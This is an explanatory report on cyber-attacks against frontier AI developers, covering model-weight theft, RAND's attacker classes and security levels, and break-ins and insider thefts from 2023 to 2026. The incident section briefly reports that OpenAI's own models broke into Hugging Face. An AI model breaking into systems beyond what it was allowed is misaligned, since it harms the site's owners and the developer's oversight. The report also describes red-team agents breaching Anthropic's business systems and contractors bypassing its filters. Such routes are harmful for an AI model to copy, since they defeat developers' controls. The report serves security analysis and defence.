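# Cyber-attacks on AI developers and critical systems, and the case for putting security before more capable AI

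## What attackers want from AI developers, and the argument for security first

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Businesses and governments use their models to write software and analyse data. The models can also find weaknesses in the software behind critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as banks, hospitals and power grids whose failure would endanger the public. Thieves and spies therefore have a reason to break into the developers. Attackers who use the models, whether stolen or not, could also threaten everyone else.

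Some security researchers, former officials and writers on AI have concluded that security should come before further gains in capability. Some want more spending on security now, others want developers to hold back particular models, and a few want AI development as a whole to slow down.

### Model weights

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called model weights. The developer starts with a structure of simple calculations, called the architecture, and trains it on huge quantities of text. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the calculations produce useful output. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and suitable computers can run the model.

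Finding the right values for a model's weights takes an enormous amount of computing, while using them takes very little. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put running costs at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. The prices are now old, but *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model serves users, describes the same imbalance, in which a competitor who obtained the weights could reuse them or sell access to them at negligible extra cost. The thief would still need computers, some engineering skill and the model's architecture, which an expert can sometimes work out from the weights.

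The size of a frontier model's weights helps defenders. The weights fill terabytes, so an intruder who reaches them must still move an unusually large amount of data out of the building, usually over the network. Security specialists call this step exfiltration, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how far a thief could shrink the file first.

Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer's safeguards stop working. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, explained why in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer watches the requests that reach its own servers, but a thief runs the model elsewhere. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of further training removes those refusals. As evidence that users could easily get around the refusals,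 Nevo cited Llama, a Meta model whose weights leaked in 2023. Nevo did not count the leak as a major security event, because Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway.

The developer also can't undo a theft. A company that loses its customers' passwords can reset them, but nothing comparable exists for weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. A website can take down its copy, but private copies survive, and the developer can't make the people who hold them apply a correction. The same is true of stolen weights. A stolen model does become outdated as better ones are released. Nevo granted that this matters if the worry is which country has the best AI, though even then a theft might be worth years of progress. If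 the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the release of a better model a few months later doesn't reduce the danger.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because a competent spy would leave few traces and the victim might prefer not to publish what it found.

### Other targets

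Model weights are the most obvious target, but a frontier developer's research ideas may be worth as much. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines these ideas as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold reduction each year. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. According to the paper, for example, a developer who had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) before it was published could have made each later model markedly more useful. To exploit a stolen idea, the thief would need computing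 power, data and engineers, or a buyer who had them.

Ideas are also harder to guard than model weights. Weights can be kept on a few locked-down servers, but an idea is recorded in code and documents and known to everyone who works with it. Some of the most important advances are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Training data matters less to most thieves, since developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Customer data matters more, because people and companies send private conversations, contracts and source code to AI models, and a criminal can profit from this material without knowing anything about AI.

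An attacker may also want to cause damage rather than steal. Shutting down a data centre would interrupt training and cut off customers. Secretly altering a model could be worse, because one model may support customer service, programming and data analysis in thousands of organisations at once. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible measures by importance, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring the company business, although the top-ranked measure is a job for governments.

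### The attackers

Criminals want money, which they can get by demanding a ransom, selling customer data, or using a stolen model without safeguards for fraud and hacking. Openly selling access to the model as a cheap rival service would be a poor business, because the thief would be unlikely to match the developer's computing capacity and would reveal the theft.

Rival companies want to avoid the cost of research and training, and they may not need to break in to do so. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without stealing the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of distilling American models on a large scale.

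An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier who misuses access that the company properly granted. The motive may be money or conviction, and some insiders act under threat. Nevo gave the example of a chief executive who is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 employees that they would never steal the weights. If all 50 can read the whole file, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The 98 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. Even so, the number of people with access clearly matters a great deal, however carefully the company chooses them.

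State actors (hackers or spies who work for a government or with its backing) have the widest range of aims. A government might want a rival country's best model for its own military, intelligence services or AI research, perhaps before the developer has released it. It might also want to read what foreign customers type into the model, or to sabotage a competitor's progress. Governments also have abilities that other attackers lack, including the power to recruit or coerce insiders.

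One of these means is a stock of zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about or has not fixed, so even customers who install every update remain exposed. Any skilled hacker may find one, but states can collect them in large numbers. Nevo said that Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the flaws they discover to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. A capable attacker can also break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to vendors. Nevo considered machine-learning software particularly weak because its makers have rushed to market.

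States can also be patient. In an operation that began in 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. By Nevo's account, the attackers then chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the US Treasury, and had access for roughly 14 months before anyone noticed.

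### The argument for security first

The argument has four premises:

1. Frontier models and the research behind them are valuable, and some would be dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Capable adversaries, states above all, want them.
3. The developers' present defences would not stop those adversaries.
4. Strong defences take longer to build than the next, more capable model.

The least disputed of these claims is that the assets are valuable. How dangerous the assets are depends on the model, and RAND described the assessment of large-scale risks from particular models as a young field.

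Most of the public evidence about what adversaries want is testimony. Gekker and colleagues cite the US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment, which named AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services. They also say the experts they consulted consistently reported active targeting by states. Outsiders cannot easily check such statements because governments tend to classify the details.

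*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, of which only the top two are meant to stop states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ratings came from two unnamed people, and that Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had conceded in its own August 2026 risk report that its safeguards could not handle state attackers with chains of new zero-days, and that no frontier developer met that standard. This admission carries more weight than the anonymous ratings because it goes against the company's own interest.

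Bengio and colleagues judge that a developer could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and the hardware supply would probably take years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) draws a similar lesson from RAND's work and urges an early start. AI development moves faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that computing for frontier training grows about fivefold a year and that better methods multiply its effect by about three, so effective computing grows roughly fifteenfold a year. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official whom Mehta quotes, wants companies to isolate their systems and restrict what employees can see, measures that could also slow work on new models.

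The four premises support different conclusions depending on what other assumptions are added. The weakest conclusion is that developers and governments should spend on security now, before the need arises. RAND reached it in 2024, when it called for investment "starting today" and well beyond what companies then seemed likely to make. This conclusion requires little more than the assumption that the protection is worth its cost, and a developer could accept it without delaying any model release.

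A security condition is a stricter requirement, under which a developer does not train a particular model further, or does not release it, until stated protections are in place. It also assumes that, for some models, the risk avoided outweighs what is lost by waiting. For theft, this means Δp × L > C, where Δp is how much the delay reduces the chance of theft, L is the harm a theft would do, and C is everything lost through the delay, including competitive position. Nobody has good figures for these quantities, so in practice the condition also relies on someone being able to say which models are dangerous enough to justify a delay and to check that the protections work.

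The strongest conclusion is that AI capabilities in general should advance more slowly until security catches up. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, defends a version of this for the United States. American developers often justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China. Harjas replies that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, and that the worst time to lose it would be just after someone had built an AI that could do AI research better than people, because the developers would then have no spare time to make that AI safe.

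The four premises justify a slowdown only under two further assumptions. The first is that conditions on individual models would not be enough, perhaps because the research ideas leak along with the models. The second is that a slowdown would leave the more careful developers better off. This second assumption is false if competitors who never agreed to wait catch up by their own work, or if the developers do not use the extra time to improve their defences.

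### Securing the developer and securing everyone else

In these debates, "security" means both protecting AI developers and protecting the world's systems against what the models can do. On the first, RAND notes that most uses of a model's weights do not require anyone to read out the whole file, so a developer can place the weights behind an interface that lets staff run the model without being able to copy it. On the second, according to Bengio and colleagues, Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google uses to look for zero-days, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Defenders who find a flaw first can repair it before an attacker exploits it.

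Different people have to do this work. A developer can restrict access to its own servers, but it cannot install a repair in every hospital and power company that runs the faulty software. The deadlines also differ. Weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them, even if the developer never releases the model, so protection has to be ready before training ends. Everyone else normally has until release to prepare for a model's hacking skills. A theft removes that time, because the attacker then has an unrestricted model that can find zero-days, while the owners of the vulnerable systems may not know it exists.

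## RAND's study of how model weights could be stolen

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024. In it, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues asked who might try to steal a frontier model, how they might do it and what a developer would need to stop them. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later studied the theft of research ideas, they kept RAND's five classes of attacker, drew up five matching levels of defence and listed 44 methods of attack instead of the original 38.

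### Attackers and methods

The study is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts, supplemented by academic papers, government documents and commercial security reports. Fourteen of the experts held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked for frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

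The researchers used these sources to compile 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it. Failing that, they included it if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret.

The vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the victim's machines, stealing or abusing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as planting malicious code in machine-learning software. The other four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the use of people through bribery, extortion or planted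 employees. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

Attackers differ in money, skill, staff and existing access, which Nevo and colleagues simplified into a single scale of operational capacity. The scale classifies operations, so the same intelligence service might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

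| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker taking opportunities | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
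| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

State operations also have advantages that money alone doesn't buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 operations for the few targets they care about most.

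RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside syndicates. A disgruntled employee has access but lacks a syndicate's ten people and million dollars. The two are grouped because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures overlap only in part.

### How the scores change from amateurs to states

For every vector and class, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against a single target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. Five of the 38 rows show how much the methods differ.

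| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having many zero-days ready to use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting into a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An amateur who tries to trick staff succeeds about half the time, and resources beyond those of a competent criminal improve the odds only a little. Attackers differ more in their access to zero-days, which are unknown software flaws. A syndicate that spends months on one company has a good chance of finding one, but only states are likely to have a stock of them. An intruder may need several, because a careful developer puts multiple barriers in front of its weights and each one may require a new flaw.

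Planting a candidate is harder still for anyone but a state. The applicant has to be good enough to get the job and willing to stay in it until an opportunity comes up. The experts gave criminals the lowest score, a standard state operation about an even chance, and a top-priority one better than 80 per cent.

RAND counts eight vectors like this one, out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. Others include armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals a machine gives off while running. The boundary of this group is evidently soft, since the table yields nine if a military takeover of the site is included, which only an OC5 operation has much chance of carrying out, and the study's summary mentions "about a dozen".

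Most of a state's advantage comes from the less exotic vectors. OC1 attackers have at least a 60 per cent chance of success (a score of 4 or 5) with none of the 38 vectors, OC2 attackers with two, OC3 with 13, OC4 with 18 and OC5 with 29. A well-funded criminal group (OC3) already has many ways into an ordinary company, and a government that makes the theft a top priority (OC5) can expect most methods to work.

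### How far to trust the scores

Each score is a rough midpoint of expert opinion and is less exact than it looks. RAND circulated draft figures, collected objections and then brought experts together in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on figures they thought were wrong. If nobody objected to a score, the experts may have agreed with it, or few of them may have known enough to object.

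RAND asked the experts to imagine an attack on an average technology company with security products that anyone can buy, so a score of 5 doesn't mean that a state has a better than 80 per cent chance of succeeding against OpenAI or Anthropic today.

The one exception is that, where a method exists to defeat a particular defence, the experts assumed that the defence was in place. Their estimate for isolated networks therefore applies to a network that really is cut off, and they still gave a top-priority state operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success. This is sobering because isolation is central to the highest security level, though the rest of the imagined company had only ordinary protection.

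An attack on one vector counts as a success in the scores if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even if it doesn't complete the theft. If a theft takes three independent steps and the attacker has a 70 per cent chance at each, the whole operation succeeds with probability 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. If the attacker has two independent ways to take each step, each with a 70 per cent chance, the probability rises to (1 − 0.3²)³, or about 75 per cent. We can't tell from the scores which case is closer to reality.

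Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A method with a 10 per cent chance of working would receive the lowest score, which RAND describes as likely infeasible, but ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The top countries can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a low score against a state is less reassuring than it seems.

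The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and about the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about physical entry, attacks through suppliers, spies, and what states can do. This disagreement is a problem for the case for putting security first, which depends mainly on the threat from states.

Nevo and colleagues suspected that their scores were too low. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so any estimate based on public cases would miss most of the relevant evidence. Cost estimates can also make the scores too low. If developing a way to break into a web browser costs $500,000, a state that has already paid for one can use it again for much less. Both are good reasons for caution, although outsiders cannot check what the experts said about secret attacks.

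The study mostly covers secret theft by a foreign country. Protecting model weights would be significantly harder for a developer whose own government was prepared to use its powers against it.

Some of the scores are probably also out of date. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors as liable to change quickly, and AI now gives small teams help that they did not have in 2024. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The scores for OC1 and OC2, the categories for a lone hacker with little money, may now be too low.

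### The five security levels

Each security level describes the protection needed to stop the attacker class with the same number. To choose the measures for each level, RAND identified the vector each measure was meant to block and placed the measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Side-channel attacks, for example, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 at OC4, and the first protection against the simplest of them appears at SL4. RAND later adjusted the lists with the experts, so the rule explains the lists' general shape but not every item.

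The levels are cumulative. SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern commercial products sensibly. The company keeps the weights in a cloud provider's data centre, requires more than a password to log in, records who has had access and installs updates fairly often. These measures stop amateurs but few more capable attackers.

At SL2 the company applies good security practice everywhere. It stores weights only on servers, never on employees' own machines, encrypts them, keeps track of every copy and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 includes no measures to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

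At SL3, the developer assumes that an attacker may already be inside. Even authorised staff can use the weights only through restricted software that makes copying difficult, and some sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer watches for suspicious behaviour by employees. It also shows an elite outside team the system's design and pays them to try to break in. It checks its suppliers, including its air-conditioning supplier. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so that one failure should not expose them.

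At SL4 the developer no longer trusts ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Physical devices limit how fast data can leave the weight storage, since an intruder might alter a program that did the same job. Confidential computing protects the weights even while a chip is processing them. The developer also occasionally tests its employees' integrity, vets its investors and maintains four independent layers of security. These measures reduce convenience and productivity much more than those at SL3.

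SL5 adds a completely isolated network for weights that are not serving users, protection equivalent to that given to top-secret government information, and eight independent layers of security. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system can "likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The first view implies that most spending beyond SL3 is wasted. If the second is right, no affordable amount of security will protect a model that a leading state badly wants, and the only safe course may be not to create it.

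The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Experts were similarly divided over limits on how much data a protected system may send out, which some called extremely useful and others called both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They overwhelmingly agreed that developers need sound basic infrastructure and should adopt confidential computing, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

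### How long SL5 would take

Nevo and colleagues wrote that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time, and that no available method would protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. They gave five years as an example of how long it might take to develop and install what was missing, but showed no calculation behind the figure. RAND announced the study in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), on 30 May. Five years from then would be mid-2029, but the five years begin only when someone starts the work.

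The obstacle to the measures RAND proposed was mostly engineering, because the study left out any that needed new scientific research or might prove impossible. One proposal was a specialised machine that would let a model answer questions without letting anyone read out its weights. Banks and other companies already use comparable devices, called hardware security modules, to guard encryption keys. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models, though the design limits connectivity and keeps the software fixed.

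RAND thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to meet every SL5 requirement. This is plausible, since the people who know most about how states carry out such attacks work for governments.

RAND was more optimistic about the near term. It listed eight urgent steps, including gathering the weights into a few controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access and setting up programmes against insider threats. It judged that a company that prioritised these steps could complete most of them within about a year. All of them except confidential computing correspond to measures at SL3 or below, so a developer that had followed the advice promptly could have covered much of SL3 by the middle of 2025.

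These estimates support spending on security early. They give less support to holding back a particular model until its security reaches SL4 or SL5, because RAND deliberately did not say which models need which level, and noted a lively debate about whether some need securing at all.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that both companies were at or just below SL3. Faisal notes that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered the agency's request for comment.

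The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders and organised criminals. A developer slightly below it can't count on stopping either. Mehta writes that the companies' safeguards may be effective against cybercriminals, but under RAND's definitions that is safe to assume only if they have fully reached SL3.

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, has studied both companies' security practices and told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Because she has studied those practices, her judgement carries more weight than a general warning about China, though the coverage doesn't list the SL3 measures she found missing.

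Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who had also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security. She said they should "frankly be required to do a lot more". Nevo and colleagues thanked her, among other experts, for contributing to the 2024 study, so her support for stricter security is not wholly independent of RAND's.

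Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems is a fair one to make against a precise rating. An outsider can't easily tell how many employees can reach the weights, whether the software they use prevents copying, or whether two layers of security would fail together. RAND also presented its lists as guidance, not a formal standard, so a company might lack a listed measure but achieve the same protection in another way. The details outsiders can't see might also be worse than they suppose.

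A single rating for a whole company can also hide differences in its security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the level describes the companies, not their models. Nevo and colleagues considered five settings in which a model needs protection, including training, research and public use, and a developer may guard one much better than another.

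But none of this does much to show that the companies could stop state attackers. Anthropic would have to be at SL4 to stop even standard state operations, and its August admission about state attackers suggests that it is not. Whether it has reached SL3 is still disputed, but that level matters mainly for stopping criminals and insiders.

Some developers appear to be working towards the higher levels. SL4 calls for a security team with experience of state attackers, and Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes developers recruiting such people, reportedly from the CIA in OpenAI's case. But experienced staff are only one SL4 requirement, and new recruits can't quickly replace hardware or rebuild a data centre.

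Rosen wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help, which fits RAND's view in the 2024 study that companies could not reach SL5 by themselves. Neuberger calls for compulsory measures, which would also require a way to check compliance. A separate RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries identified verification as one of four elements that such rules need to work. An inspector with access to the developers' internal systems could also settle most of the argument over the December ratings.

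## Break-ins and insider theft at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

RAND's scores are expert guesses about an average technology company. Real incidents at AI developers offer only a partial check on them, because the public usually hears of a case only when the victim, a prosecutor or the intruder discloses it. Six cases between 2023 and 2026 are well enough known to compare. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but that episode is not among the six. No intruder in the six cases is publicly known to have taken a leading model's weights.

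### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and read an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Cade Metz revealed the breach in The New York Times in July 2024, citing two unnamed people who knew of it. They said the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Metz did not report how the hacker got in or how long the access lasted.

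OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but a state hacker has every reason to look like a private one, and OpenAI went without the help of the agency best placed to tell the difference.

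Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later cited the incident as a sign of weak security. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the intrusion and told its board before he joined the company, and that it disagreed with his account of its security. Neither disputed that outsiders learned of the intrusion more than a year after it happened.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

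Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, moved more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. When he began copying the documents, a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him as its chief technology officer. By early 2023 he was also setting up his own AI company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

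None of this took any hacking skill. The March 2024 indictment alleged that Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Copying the text instead of moving the original files helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed some further uploads in early December 2023 and questioned him, but Ding said he only wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. According to the indictment, Google later learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive, and then found the earlier uploads at the end of December, about 19 months after the first one.

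The stolen documents described hardware and software for training large models but contained no model weights. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

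The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced in March 2024 that prosecutors had charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. A new indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven counts and added seven counts of economic espionage. The two offences can rest on the same stolen documents, but economic espionage also requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

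Less than seven months after that conviction, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The prosecution had shown the jury Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing power up to international standards, but Chhabria did not think this was enough. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

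The trade-secret convictions stood, and each carried a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding was also ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, although Business Today (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

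In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, and barred Americans from buying significant stakes in them. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, which was no longer true. The sanctions law applies without that conviction, because it covers foreigners who take part in or profit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government is behind it.

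After the August ruling, Ding's case is poor evidence of Chinese state espionage against AI developers, though people often cite it as proof. It is better evidence about Google's defences. If the judge was right that the theft was feeble, then Google, one of the world's most experienced technology companies, failed to detect a feeble effort by one employee for a year and a half.

### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview, spring 2026

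AI developers pay many outside workers, usually hired through other firms, to chat with their models and rate the answers. In April 2026 Anthropic received a tip that a few of these contractors were using its models for their own purposes. The company confirmed that they had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. One of the models they used was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability.

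Anthropic described the incident in a risk report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and repaired the flaw the same day. It said nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

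On 24 April, *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) had described unauthorised use of Mythos by a group on the chat service Discord. The two accounts may concern the same people, but this is unconfirmed.

The incident shows how using a model without permission differs from stealing it. The contractors had access to one of the world's most capable models for two weeks, until Anthropic cancelled the key. If they had copied the weights, the 90-minute response would have achieved very little. But two weeks may be long enough to do serious harm with a model that can find software flaws, and the company learned of the problem from an outsider.

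A larger lapse on the same contractor platforms makes the slow detection easier to understand. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run there from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had left it to the outside firms to vet these people, and conceded that someone seeking to build a weapon could probably have got a job at one of those firms.

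Nevo's point about 50 employees applies much more strongly to 50,000 contractors. Even if only one in 10,000 had bad intentions, that would be five people, so a company with that many contractors has to limit what each can do.

Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and most of the rest from authorised tests. Employees read the remaining 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that other unknown problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought. The company deserves some credit for publishing this, but it had missed these platforms entirely in its February risk report, so its assurances about systems it has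 not yet re-examined deserve somewhat less trust than before.

### Hacktron and Cathedral, autumn 2026

Two small security firms then broke into the two best-known AI companies and told them about it. In September, three researchers at the Indian firm Hacktron described how they had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help, CBS News reported. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, says the break-in took under 72 hours and sees it as a sign of how fast AI is lowering the skill needed for sophisticated hacking.

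Three people working for three days put in nine person-days. That is within the several weeks of one professional's work that RAND allows for OC2, its second-weakest class of attacker.

In October the American start-up Cathedral, whose founders had worked for the US government's former cost-cutting body DOGE, announced that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems. Agents are AI programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used, after less than 12 hours of work. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the affected systems handled sales, personnel and IT. The agents found salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages from Slack, the company's internal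 chat service.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion and called it limited. It said the intrusion had exposed some customer contact and account details, but the agents had not reached model weights, source code or people's conversations with Claude. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic's monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral contacted the company, and that Anthropic blocked the access that day. Anthropic had found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

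Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. Some scepticism about Cathedral's wider claims is reasonable, because a security start-up gains a lot of attention from a famous victim. But Anthropic confirmed the central fact, even though it had its own reputation to protect.

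Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems was a huge problem for everyone. Cathedral's success therefore reflects less badly on Anthropic in particular. The problem is still worrying, because an AI developer has to withstand attackers who would never bother with an ordinary business.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

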